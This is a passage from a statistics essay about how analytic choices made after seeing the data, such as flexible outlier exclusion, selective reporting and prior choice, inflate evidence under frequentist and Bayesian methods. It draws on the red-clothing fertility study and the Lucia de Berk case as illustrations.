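Gelman and Loken apply the argument to several published studies. In one, the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported in 2013 that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Their evidence came from 100 volunteers on the internet and 24 college students.

Beall and Tracy's hypothesis left many details open. They combined red and pink, but a difference in only one of the colours would also have fitted their theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. Another study in the same journal that year, on fertility and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If many women had worn red in the first few days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have followed that precedent and dropped those days.

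Beall and Tracy also did not strictly follow their exclusion rules. Women were supposed to be more than five days from the start of their period, but 9 of the 24 students and 22% of the internet sample did not meet this condition and stayed in the analysis. The internet sample was meant to include only women under 40, but the oldest was 47. Beall and Tracy also dropped 31% of all participants because their answers about dates were not precise or confident enough.

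Beall and Tracy replied that they had run the studies "with the sole purpose of testing one specific hypothesis", drawn from earlier research, including their own. They said they had chosen days 6 to 14 beforehand because that range was standard in their field. In a later note, they objected that Gelman and Loken were implying Beall and Tracy had tried all kinds of analyses before selecting one.

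Gelman answered that his paper with Loken had argued the opposite. It accepts that Beall and Tracy ran one analysis and had their hypothesis first. But "fertile women wear more red or pink" is a scientific hypothesis that many statistical tests could support, and Beall and Tracy had not recorded which test they would use. Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise people for what they would have done with other data. They reply that a p-value is itself a statement about other data, so anyone who reports one has to accept being asked what they would have done with such data.

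Nobody can prove what Beall and Tracy would have done with different data, but their next study, which found no effect, gives some indication. They then proposed that the effect depends on the weather, found some support for this in their old data, and ran a further study of 209 women, which showed the predicted pattern. Gelman saw this as a case of different data leading to a different analysis. His criticism is fair for the study that found no effect, but less so for the last one, because they proposed the weather hypothesis before collecting those data.

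Tracy and Beall also pooled all 779 women from their four samples and reported that the original effect still held. The odds of wearing red or pink were 1.76 times as high at peak fertility, defined as days 7 to 14 (p = 0.046). The original samples had given odds ratios of 3.85 and 8.67. A drop like this is typical when researchers first notice an effect because chance has exaggerated it, although Tracy and Beall had expected a weaker effect because of the weather.

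A researcher could also accept that different data would have led to a different analysis, and say that a paper should report what turned up. Gelman and Loken sympathise with this answer and say that much of their own work proceeds this way. But the researcher can then no longer claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

### How exclusion rules create significant results

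Researchers can easily justify exclusions afterwards. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 articles that analysed reaction times. Some researchers discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others set the limit at 150, 200 or 300. The limits for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Vankov (2023) found that even the same researchers used different methods in different studies of the same phenomenon.

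*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) cites a survey in which 38.2% of respondents admitted to excluding data after looking at how this would affect the results. Published articles may not reveal such exclusions. In *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) examined psychology articles that mentioned no exclusions and found that in 41% of them, the sample size implied by the statistical tests did not match the stated one. Missing answers may explain some of these mismatches. Articles that reported removing outliers did not have weaker evidence than the others, but this comparison is unreliable if many of the others removed outliers without reporting it.

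Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated a researcher who tries several ways of identifying outliers when there is no real effect. The false-positive rate was about 15% with three methods chosen at random and almost 30% with all twelve. They also cite an earlier simulation in which the researcher chose only between cut-offs of 2, 2.5 and 3 standard deviations, and the rate reached 45% when the data were skewed.

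A fixed rule can cause trouble too, if the researcher applies it to each group separately. Suppose two groups of eight people have these reaction times, in milliseconds:

| Group | Reaction times | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400, 410, 420, 430, 440, 450, 460, 570 | 447.5 |
| 2 | 430, 450, 470, 490, 510, 530, 550, 570 | 500 |

A standard t-test, which compares the two means, gives p = 0.06. The researcher then removes anyone more than two standard deviations from the mean of their own group. This rule excludes the 570 in group 1, which is 2.3 standard deviations from its group's mean, but keeps the 570 in group 2, which is only 1.4 from its group's mean. The p-value falls to 0.004. If the researcher had measured distances from the mean of all 16 people, neither 570 would have counted as an outlier and p would still be 0.06.

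The person removed was the strongest evidence in group 1 against a difference between the groups. Removing that person widened the gap between the means and made group 1 more uniform, both of which lower the p-value. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2021) reports that exclusions within groups can raise the false-positive rate to 43%. A survey of recent papers in a leading psychology journal showed that the practice was common.

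André recommends exclusion rules that ignore which group a person belongs to. In a randomised experiment where the treatment does nothing, each person would have had the same score in either group. A rule that ignores the groups therefore removes the same people however the random assignment turns out, and the assignment of those who remain is still random. A rule applied within groups removes different people depending on the assignment, which the usual t-test doesn't account for. A researcher who still wants to use such a rule could get a valid p-value by shuffling the group labels thousands of times and reapplying the rule after each shuffle.

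Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, objects that even a blind rule can distort the results. If the treatment raises scores, applying the same cut-off to both groups mostly removes low scores from the control group and high scores from the treatment group, which brings the means closer together. In one simulation with a large real effect and 250 people in each group, the estimate was 18% too small, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56% of the time.

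Karch also found false-positive rates of up to 100% when the two groups had equal means but one had four times the variance of the other and the data were skewed. The analyst then removes more outliers from the long tail of the more variable group, which creates a difference between the means. This does not refute André's argument as applied to a randomised experiment in which the treatment has no effect at all, because the two groups then have the same variance. But a treatment might make scores more variable without changing their average, and non-randomised groups, such as men and women, may already differ in variance. Karch would keep the outliers and use statistical methods that are less sensitive to them.

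*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination* defends excluding outliers within groups when a common cut-off would make selection bias worse. For example, if one group has a harder task, a single limit for "too slow" would mostly remove genuine answers from that group. The right rule therefore depends on where bad data are likely to come from, which a researcher can often work out before seeing the data. *Truncating the Likelihood Allows Outlier Exclusion Without Overestimating the Evidence* shows that excluding outliers can also inflate Bayes factors, so switching to them does not avoid the problem.

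### Which choices do the most damage

Exclusion is one of twelve strategies that Stefan and Schönbrodt compare. They all fall under the heading of p-hacking, which means running several tests and reporting only those that give the desired result. These are some of the false-positive rates they found when there was no real effect:

| Strategy | Setting | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among outcomes | 10 unrelated outcomes | About 40% |
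| Excluding outliers | 12 methods | Almost 30% |
| Transforming variables, for example by taking logarithms | 3 transformations | More than 25% |
| Testing subgroups | One split, such as men and women | Just over 10% |
| Dividing a continuous variable into categories | 3 ways of dividing it | About 10% |
| Switching to another test of the same difference | 7 tests | About 7.5% |
| Rounding p down to 0.05 | Any value below 0.06 | 6% |

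These figures depend on how persistent the simulated researcher is, so they do not give a fixed ranking. The false positive rate rises with the number of tests and with how much the data differ from one test to the next. Testing ten unrelated outcomes gives ten separate chances of a false positive, so the rate is close to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Seven tests of the same difference in the same data raise the rate less because they mostly give the same result.

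Larger samples rarely help when there is no effect, because one test in twenty gives p below 0.05 by chance at any sample size. When researchers combine strategies, each adds less than it would alone. Trying three outlier methods raised the false positive rate by 10 percentage points on its own, but by only 3.5 after several other strategies had failed.

All these simulations assume that the effect does not exist, but many effects studied in real research do. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) concluded from text-mining that p-hacking is widespread but that its influence seems weak compared with the real effects that scientists measure. They did not expect it to change many conclusions drawn from large bodies of studies, but that is less reassuring for a single surprising study, such as the one on red shirts.

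Stefan and Schönbrodt also point out that the false-positive rate depends on how many tests the researcher would have been willing to run. A researcher who finds significance on the first test and stops has the same error rate as an equally determined one who needs ten tests, even though the first ran only one analysis and hid nothing.

### Do unreported tests count?

Not everyone accepts that tests a researcher ran but did not report, let alone tests the researcher only might have run, affect the error rate of the one in the paper. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that the answer depends on what one takes a significance test to be. ("Type I error" is another name for a false positive.)

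Rubin's main example is a study of whether men and women differ in self-esteem. The first test gives p = 0.061. The researcher removes an outlier, gets p = 0.032 and reports only the second result. On the philosopher Deborah Mayo's error statistical account, the relevant procedure includes both tests. The chance that at least one of them gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%, rather than the stated 5%.

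Rubin prefers what he calls the formal inference account, in which the error rate applies to the claim that the researcher reports. Removing the outlier changes the statistical null hypothesis, and the researcher made a claim only about the new one. If that hypothesis is true, a test of it gives a false positive 5% of the time. The 9.8% is the error rate for a different claim, that at least one of the two null hypotheses is false. Rubin considers it a fallacy to apply a probability for the pair to either hypothesis alone. He says that if officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce only the positive result, that athlete's test is no less accurate.

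The 9.8% figure is certainly too high for this example, because it applies to independent tests and these two share all their data except one person. Rubin notes that it is only an upper limit. Removing the outlier moved the test statistic by 0.28. If removal always moved it by that much, towards or away from zero with equal probability, the false positive rate would be about 7%.

Rubin is also right about the athletes, but each athlete's test addresses a separate question. In the self-esteem study, both tests address whether men and women differ, and the researcher would have answered yes if either had been significant. Few readers care about the narrower hypothesis that men and women who are not outliers differ. *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons* makes the same point about a study with five outcome measures. If the researcher would have singled out any measure that improved,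 the hypothesis under test is that at least one of them improved. For five independent measures, the false-positive rate is 23%.

Rubin accepts that hiding results can bias the broader scientific conclusion, but only under certain conditions. He illustrates this with a cartoon where researchers test 20 colours of jelly bean and announce that the green ones are linked to acne. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each test all 20 colours, and no colour has any effect. About 50 laboratories will find a significant result for green, which is the 5% error rate that Rubin defends. But about 642 will find a significant result for at least one colour, and each of these could report that jelly beans cause acne.

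Rubin argues that the 19 unreported results matter only if they are relevant to the claim and count as evidence of no effect. If the tests were too weak to provide such evidence, he says, their results are merely an absence of evidence and readers can ignore them. This applies the neutral rule from the suitcase example, giving every disappointing result a likelihood ratio of 1.

The correct ratio is below 1 even for weak tests. Suppose the claim is that all colours of jelly bean cause acne, and each test has only a 20% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. A non-significant result has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.95 if jelly beans do not cause acne, a ratio of 0.84. Nineteen independent non-significant results have a combined ratio of 0.038. The significant result for green has a ratio of 0.2/0.05, or 4. The combined ratio for all 20 results is 0.15, so together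 they are evidence against the claim, although the one published result supports it.

Rubin's most practical objection is that nobody can calculate the "actual" error rate, because nobody knows how many tests a researcher would have run on other data. This applies to the red-shirt study and to any other case of T(y; φ(y)), so we cannot assign the simulated rates of 30% or 60% to a particular paper. But the objection does not support a rate of 5%, which would be correct only if the researcher would have used the same rules on any data.

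## Does Bayes' theorem protect against choices made after seeing the data?

An error rate depends on what a researcher would have done with other data, which is why Rubin and his opponents disagree about what to count. Bayes' theorem seems to avoid this dispute because it uses only the probability of the observed data.

### Why a Bayesian can ignore analyses that nobody ran

Suppose someone suspects that a coin lands heads three times in four, and twelve flips give nine heads and three tails. If the plan was to flip the coin twelve times, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin gives at least nine heads, which is 0.073. If the plan was to flip until the third tail, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin needs at least twelve flips to give three tails, which is 0.033. The same flips give a significant result only under the second plan.

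The likelihood ratio is 0.75⁹ × 0.25³ / 0.5¹², or 4.8, under either plan. The plan affects how many orders of heads and tails count as the same result (220 or 55), but that number appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

Statisticians call the general rule the likelihood principle. It holds that all the evidence the data provide about a set of hypotheses is contained in the probabilities those hypotheses give to the observed data. Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, quotes the philosopher Kotzen's version, which is that, once the priors are fixed, "likelihoods of non-actual outcomes on the various hypotheses under consideration are irrelevant".

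On this view, it doesn't matter what Beall and Tracy would have done if more women had worn red early in their cycles. A Bayesian who had fixed a model and a prior, and who used everything the women reported, would get the same posterior regardless of those hypothetical choices. This is an advantage over p-values, but it requires that the data did not shape the model or the prior, that the analyst leaves nothing out, and that readers know how the data reached them.

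### A hypothesis fitted to the data

Suppose the suitcase clerk leaves Helen's column of probabilities blank until the case is open. The case contains two pieces of climbing gear, an office shirt and a toy, so the clerk fills in 0.5 for climbing gear, 0 for other sports kit, and 0.25 each for office clothes and children's things. These add up to 1, so they pass the test that the neutral rule failed. The likelihood ratio for the four items is now 13 instead of 2.67, and the probability that the case is Helen's rises from 21% to 57%.

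The clerk could do this with any suitcase in the office, and the result would always favour Helen or, at worst, be neutral. One of the available columns is the strangers' own, which always gives a ratio of 1, so the best-fitting column gives at least 1.

A clerk who has no idea what Helen packs should average over the possible columns instead of picking one. If all columns are equally plausible, the average probability of finding these four items in her luggage is 1/420 (about 0.0024), compared with 0.0012 for a stranger's. The ratio is about 2, which gives a posterior probability of 17%. The average is low because it includes all the columns that give these items a low probability.

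An ordinary Bayes factor averages each model's likelihood over the prior. The posterior Bayes factor averages it over the posterior, which already reflects the data. *Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past* objects that this uses the data twice and favours the more complex model. For example, in a test of whether a mean is zero, with a very spread-out prior for a non-zero mean, the posterior Bayes factor favours a non-zero mean whenever the estimate is more than 0.83 standard errors from zero. When the mean really is zero, that happens 40% of the time, however large the sample.

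### Ten searches and one reported hit

Reporting only part of the data causes a different error. Suppose a historian searches an archive for documents that support a hypothesis H. A search produces a hit with probability 0.5 if H is true and 0.05 if H is false, so one hit has a likelihood ratio of 10. Prior odds of 1 to 5 become posterior odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

Now suppose the historian has searched ten archives, with independent results, and would report a single hit however many there were. The report then tells readers only that there was at least one hit. The probability of that is 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999 if H is true and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401 if it is false. The ratio is 2.49, and the posterior probability is 33%. The correct figure depends on how many searches lie behind the report:

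| Searches run | Probability of at least one hit if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.098 | 7.7 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.226 | 4.3 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.401 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 1.1 | 18% |

A reader who thinks the historian is equally likely to have run one search or ten should average the probabilities in each column before dividing, which gives a ratio of 3.3 and a posterior of 40%. This is closer to the result for ten searches than for one, because a historian who searches ten archives is more likely to have a hit to report.

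If the historian published all ten results, one hit and nine misses, the evidence would count heavily against H. Each miss has a ratio of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, so the ten results together have a ratio of 0.031, which leaves H with a probability of 0.6%. The likelihood principle applies to this full record. A reader who sees only the hit and calculates 67% has applied Bayes' theorem correctly but to the wrong event, a single result rather than a hit selected from ten.

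Giordano makes the same point about measurements. Suppose a dishonest assistant keeps measuring a quantity θ until a value x falls in a small region C around 20, and hands over only that value. The analyst should use this likelihood:

p(x | θ, selection) = p(x | θ) / P(a measurement falls in C | θ)

If C is small enough, the numerator and denominator change in proportion as θ changes, so their ratio is the same for every θ. The value 20 then carries no information about θ, and the correct posterior is the prior. An analyst who doesn't know about the selection will instead conclude that θ is close to 20.

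This result holds only if the assistant measures the same θ every time. Giordano introduces the example by saying that each draw measures a different quantity. In that case the ordinary posterior would be correct if the prior is, because among many quantities that follow the prior, most of those that measure 20 are close to 20. Rubin's example of drug-tested athletes also involves different quantities, but the historian's ten searches all concern one hypothesis.

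### The best of several Bayes factors

There is a limit to how far an analyst can mislead by calculating several Bayes factors and reporting the largest. Suppose the analyst fixes a null hypothesis in advance, together with m alternatives or m priors, which give the Bayes factors B₁ to Bₘ. If the null is true, each of them averages 1, for the same reason that a valid likelihood ratio averaged 1 over strangers' luggage. Their sum therefore averages m. None of them can be negative, so the largest is never greater than the sum. If the sum reached some value k more often than a fraction m/k of the time, those occasions alone would push its average above m. Therefore:

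P(largest Bayes factor ≥ k) ≤ m/k

The proof doesn't require the Bayes factors to be independent. A reader who knows m can correct the largest Bayes factor by dividing it by m, but this is usually too cautious. Dividing the historian's Bayes factor of 10 by 10 gives a ratio of 1, when the correct ratio is 2.49.

The bound doesn't apply to the clerk who fitted Helen's column to the contents, because the clerk had an unlimited number of columns to choose from. It also fails if the analyst excludes outliers in a way that makes the null hypothesis's probabilities wrong for the remaining data. The bound is also of little use when the threshold is low. Many Bayesians treat a Bayes factor above 3 as evidence of an effect, but with k = 3 the bound is 100% for three analyses.

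In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) simulated experiments with no real effect to test how easily selective reporting can produce a Bayes factor above 3. The researcher could add participants, choose among three outcomes, drop a condition or remove outliers. A researcher willing to do all of these had a 20.8% chance of reaching that threshold, compared with a 20.1% chance of getting p below 0.01. When the researcher could only increase each group from 20 to 30 people, the chances were 1.8% and 1.7%. The two standards are almost equally strict in such experiments without selection, and selection weakened them by about the same amount.

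Simonsohn also put the published result of the Beatles experiment into a Bayesian calculator. The 95% interval for how much younger the song had made the students was about the same as the conventional one. A Bayesian could dismiss a Bayes factor of this size because the prior odds of a song changing anyone's age are practically zero. That defence works well against absurd claims, but researchers mostly test plausible ones. Simonsohn cites a textbook in which Gelman and colleagues argue that a full description of the data has to include how the data were produced.

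Bayesian methods can still reduce the damage from selective publication. In *Scientific self-correction*, Romero and Sprenger (2020) simulated repeated experiments with a true effect of either zero or 0.41 standard deviations, then pooled the published estimates. Most non-significant results went unpublished when the simulated researchers used significance tests, whereas only inconclusive results, with Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3, went unpublished when they used Bayes factors. The Bayesian estimates were more accurate, sometimes much more accurate. This advantage assumes that strong evidence for the null gets published, but a researcher who wants only positive results would leave out that evidence too.

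Some researchers run significance tests first and calculate Bayes factors only for the non-significant results, hoping to show that there is no effect. Schreiner and Kunde simulated this practice in two studies (*A cautionary note against selective applications of the Bayes factor*, 2024). When a real effect existed, the practice severely overestimated the evidence for the null. More informative priors reduced the bias, but Schreiner and Kunde recommend using either significance tests or Bayes factors throughout.

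Suppose, for example, that studies of 50 people each measure a real effect of 0.28 standard deviations. A significance test misses an effect of this size about half the time. If the prior for the effect is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.71, the Bayes factor favours the null in 44% of all the studies but in 90% of the non-significant ones.

Readers cannot always tell from published results that someone has selected them. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) considers researchers or journals that infer the true effect from each result and a correct prior, then decide whether to report the result. The reported test statistics look exactly like honest reports from a field with different true effects. Readers therefore cannot use those statistics alone to put an upper limit on the consequences of selective reporting.

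### When to stop collecting data

The best-known claim that Bayesians need not worry about post hoc choice is about optional stopping, which means looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more. Suppose a coin lands heads either two times in three (H) or one time in three. Each head doubles the odds on H and each tail halves them. An analyst who wants to prove H keeps flipping until the likelihood ratio reaches 8, which takes three more heads than tails.

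The ratio is certain to reach 8 eventually if H is true, and has a one in eight chance of ever doing so if H is false. Reaching 8 is therefore eight times as likely when H is true, which is what a likelihood ratio of 8 should mean. The analyst's determination to reach 8 has done no harm, because every tail along the way counted against H.

If the null is true, the chance that one running likelihood ratio ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however often the analyst checks it. In terms of Chugg and colleagues' bet, a gambler cannot make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave. If the analyst instead runs m separate analyses and reports only the best, the bound rises to m/k, because the losing bets are left out. A p-value has no such protection, and an analyst who keeps testing as data arrive is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the null is true.

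The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used simulations to argue that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians, and *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) gives formal proofs. Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014), who were among those Rouder argued against, responded in *Reply to Rouder (2014)*. They accept that a Bayes factor keeps its meaning under any stopping rule that experimenters seem to use, and say that some of their group overstated the case when they earlier claimed otherwise. But they think researchers should care how often a given Bayes factor turns up, because journals publish strong results, and if optional stopping were generally considered safe, researchers would look for the situations where strong evidence is easiest to get.

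One such situation is when neither hypothesis is true. If the coin actually lands heads half the time, an analyst who keeps flipping will eventually reach a ratio of 8 in favour of whichever hypothesis they prefer. Rouder's guarantee applies when one of the hypotheses, including its prior, describes how the data were generated.

Few researchers take their priors literally. A common default prior for the difference between two groups gives a 15% probability to differences of more than three standard deviations, which hardly any treatment produces. The posterior odds are correct on average over effects drawn from that prior, but a researcher who doesn't expect such large effects has little use for that average. When simulations fix the true effect at one realistic value, the posterior odds are slightly wrong for a fixed sample size and much further off under optional stopping. Some default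 priors also depend on the sample size, so a researcher who stops early has to choose between the prior for the planned experiment and the prior for the actual one.

Rouder's defence is therefore sound for analysts who believe their priors and report all their data, but it does not extend to discarding data. Giordano traces the confusion to a 1963 article in which Edwards, Lindman and Savage say that stopping rules are irrelevant if they are sure to be satisfied eventually. Their example of a rule that does matter is a naturalist whom lions chase away from a watering hole before he can count how many of them drink there. They add that they would have given a better example "had we been able to think of a serious one", and Giordano considers p-hacking to be that serious example.

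### The width of the prior

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis leads the analyst to expect. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, examines a test of whether a mean is zero, using n observations with a known standard deviation of 1. Under the alternative, the prior for the mean is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor in favour of the null is:

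BF₀₁ = √(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²))

Here z is the distance of the sample mean from zero, in standard errors. A wide prior puts more probability on large effects, which leaves less for the small effect observed. As τ grows, the square root grows without limit while the other factor levels off. An analyst can therefore make any result favour the null by choosing a large enough τ.

Lovric proves that for every z above 1 or below −1, there is exactly one prior width τ at which the Bayes factor switches from favouring an effect to favouring the null. For 50 observations and z = 2 (p = 0.046), that width is 0.99. An analyst who chooses τ = 0.8 gets a Bayes factor for the null of 0.83, which favours an effect, and one who chooses 1.5 gets 1.47, which favours the null. The Bayes factor varies much more with τ in large samples. With 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, it is 0.62 at τ =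 0.05 and 20.7 at τ = 2, a 33-fold difference.

Lovric calls this a paradox because two Bayesians can draw opposite conclusions from the same data, but that overstates the disagreement in the example with 50 observations. Starting from even prior odds, one analyst would give the effect a probability of 55% and the other 41%, and both would normally call the evidence inconclusive. The disagreement is more serious in the example with 5,000 observations, although analysts who really hold expectations as different as τ = 0.05 and τ = 2 should disagree.

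The greater danger is choosing the prior's width, τ, after seeing z, especially when the researcher wants to support the null. For z = 2, no value of τ gives a Bayes factor above 2.24 in favour of an effect. The Bayes factor in favour of the null has no upper limit, although with 50 observations, reaching 10 would take a prior standard deviation of about 10, which would be hard to defend. A reader who sees results for several widths can detect a width chosen to favour either hypothesis.

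### Does a prediction count for more than a fit to known data?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether data support a hypothesis less when someone built the hypothesis to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls the view that they do "predictivism". Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, explains that whether a theory counts as predicting data depends on whether the data were used to build it, not on when they became known. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein's general relativity, but philosophers often say the theory predicted the orbit, because Einstein seems not to have used it to build the theory.

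Under the most extreme version of predictivism, a theory gets no credit for fitting known data. Dellsén calls the consequences absurd. Suppose a theory has predicted many results correctly, and a scientist then modifies it to cover one more. The improved theory would have no support, because it was designed to fit all of those results, while the inferior original would keep its support. Most philosophers now defend the weaker view that successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue in a hypothesis.

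In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that building a theory around known data is a bad method only if it does not guard against overfitting, which means treating chance variation as a real pattern. The clerk who copied the proportions of four items into Helen's column had no such guard. Cheng's proposal for comparing reference classes guards against overfitting with a formula that penalises each extra rate.

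This answer seems the most useful for evidence assessment because it directs attention to the method. If Helen had written down the same column before she lost her suitcase, the ratio of 13 would stand. Bayes' theorem gives the same ratio for that column in both cases, but the reason for believing that the column describes her differs. When the only reason is the contents of the suitcase, the clerk should go back to the average over all columns, which gives a ratio of 2. But a reader who can check how someone built a hypothesis doesn't need a successful prediction as a sign that the method was sound.

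Dellsén argues that fitting known data has an advantage. A scientist may be tempted to fabricate data to match an existing hypothesis, which is impossible if the data came before the hypothesis. Data that came first are therefore more likely to be accurate, and this makes the hypothesis somewhat more probable. Dellsén considers this compatible with weak predictivism, and both ideas apply to the Talpiot tomb. Its inscriptions were on record decades before Feuerverger's analysis, so nobody could have tailored them to his list of names, but he could have tailored the list to the inscriptions.

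### Putting all the comparisons into one model

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) give the most positive Bayesian answer to post hoc choice in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. They recommend hierarchical models, which pull estimates towards each other, much as the model for early shoppers pulled their rate towards that of a larger group. The usual correction for running many tests instead leaves each estimate unchanged and widens the interval around it.

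Take 20 colours of jelly bean, none of which affects acne, and suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.32, as in another of Giordano's examples. By chance alone, the largest estimate will be about 0.59 on average. If it belongs to green, an analyst with a very spread-out prior who treats green as the only colour tested will report a 97% probability that green jelly beans make acne worse. Three ways of handling the estimate give these results:

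| Method | Estimate for green | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Green treated as the only colour tested | 0.59 | −0.03 to 1.21 |
| Standard correction for 20 tests | 0.59 | −0.37 to 1.55 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 |

The hierarchical model here assumes that the colours' true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.14. It multiplies each estimate by the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance, 0.02/(0.02 + 0.1), or one sixth. The probability that green makes acne worse falls to 78%. In practice, the analyst would estimate the spread of the true effects from all 20 results. If no colour had any effect, the estimates would vary about as much as expected by chance, and the model would move them even closer to zero.

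The protection therefore depends on having the other 19 results. If a laboratory publishes only the result for green, nobody can tell from it how much the colours vary. A hierarchical model also omits any comparison that a researcher would have made only if the data had come out differently, unless someone thinks to add it. Gelman lists his article with Hill and Yajima next to the one on forking paths in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, and admits that he now spends a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons. A commenter suggested that the earlier article's title would have caused less trouble with the condition "if we use (Bayesian) hierarchical modeling" added.

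## Where else were categories set after the evidence was known?

No model can correct for comparisons that were never recorded. Critics recovered or reconstructed enough of what was missing to quantify the effect in the prosecution of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, the interpretation of mixed DNA samples and the dispute over a "Bible code". Cases like these show that people do set categories after seeing the evidence, and how much this can change a result. They cannot show how often it happens, because people usually investigate this closely only when a result already looks wrong, and nobody counts the analyses in which the practice did no harm or escaped notice.

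### How incidents became suspicious

On 4 September 2001 a baby died at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. One of her two nurses was Lucia de Berk, whom staff were already talking about because she seemed to be present at a striking number of deaths and resuscitations. The hospital's director listed the children who had died in the previous two years and the resuscitations "about which suspicions arose". De Berk had been present at every event on the list. A retired professor of paediatrics reviewed five of the deaths and said that each child, taken separately, had been likely to die, but that the cases together looked suspicious.

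An official review, *Report of the triumvirate in the case against Mrs. de B* (Grimbergen, Groenhuijsen and Vogelzang, 2007), found that the hospital had made this selection before the police began work. The police then concentrated on her ward and on the period when she worked there. They did not look further back, to 1996 to 1998, when seven patients died on that ward before she came. Six died there in 1999 to 2001, one of them before her first shift. A new policy of letting children die at home may explain the slight fall. Grimbergen and colleagues thought the initial focus understandable, but said that the police had every reason to widen it once it was clear that all the evidence was indirect.

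According to Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, several medical experts also explicitly gave her presence as their reason for calling an incident inexplicable, and therefore suspicious. When one incident on the list turned out to have happened while she was on holiday, investigators decided that it had not been an incident after all. Classifying events by her presence could only make the count look worse for her.

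### From nine incidents to 1 in 342 million

The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist and statistician, whether chance could explain the pattern. Elffers (2002), in *Distribution of incidents of resuscitation and death*, decided against comparing the ward with other hospitals, because he saw no reliable way to say which patients were similar. He took the number of incidents on the ward as given and asked how they would fall across the shifts if nurses made no difference. De Berk had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts, and all nine incidents fell in hers. The probability of that is

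(142/1029) × (141/1028) × … × (134/1021)

or about 1 in 69 million. Elffers knew that the cluster had prompted the question, so he multiplied the probability by 27, the number of nurses needed to run the ward. He then multiplied the result by the probabilities for two wards at the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked in 1997. These were 0.028 and 0.014, and the final answer was less than 1 in 6 billion.

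Three weeks later he repeated the calculation, counting only incidents that appeared in the charges. Two deaths during her shifts were not in the charges, so he counted those shifts as "without incident". *Elaborated analysis* (Elffers, 2002) gives the result as 1 in 342 million, the figure that made the newspapers. A footnote to his first report gives 1 in 2 million if only deaths at the children's hospital count, and not successful resuscitations. The definition of an incident could therefore change the result by a factor of about 3,000.

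Elffers started the period in October 2000 because de Berk had by then qualified as a specialist children's nurse, and he said that other periods gave much the same result. He also warned that ruling out chance did not show that she had caused the incidents. For example, she might have volunteered for the hardest cases or been slow to notice a crisis. These caveats are sensible, but in all of them he took the list of incidents as correct.

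### Recounting and recalculating

The best-known mistake is the multiplication. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*, imagine an innocent nurse who has worked on 100 wards and has a probability of about one half on each. Multiplying those gives less than one in a million million million million million, although nothing unusual has happened. A standard remedy, Fisher's method, turns the product x of three independent p-values into a valid one:

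p = x × (1 − ln x + (ln x)²/2)

Gill, Fenton and Lagnado say that this would have given about 1 in 1,000 even on Elffers' own data. That appears to be an error, because the product in his second report is 2.92 × 10⁻⁹, which the formula converts to about 1 in 1.6 million.

The figure comes near 1 in 1,000 only if the counts are corrected too. *Old and new datasets*, which compares the original and corrected figures, puts seven of eleven incidents at the children's hospital in her shifts, instead of nine of nine. Two more incidents had been found in other nurses' shifts, and two of the original nine had happened after her own shift ended. Elffers' formula gives seven or more out of eleven a probability of about 1 in 5,900 for a single nurse, compared with 1 in 69 million for nine out of nine. With the smaller corrections to the other two wards, and still with the factor of 27, Fisher's method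 gives about 1 in 800. The arithmetical error had therefore exaggerated the result about 200-fold, and the miscounted incidents had exaggerated it about 2,000-fold.

The people who corrected the counts also knew which shifts were hers, and some were campaigning for her. At least one of them, the philosopher Ton Derksen, overcorrected by removing every incident that the court had not ultimately held her responsible for, which brought one estimate down to 1 in 9. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong used his figures in an early draft of *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (2010), but dropped them because removing those incidents "does not make any statistical sense".

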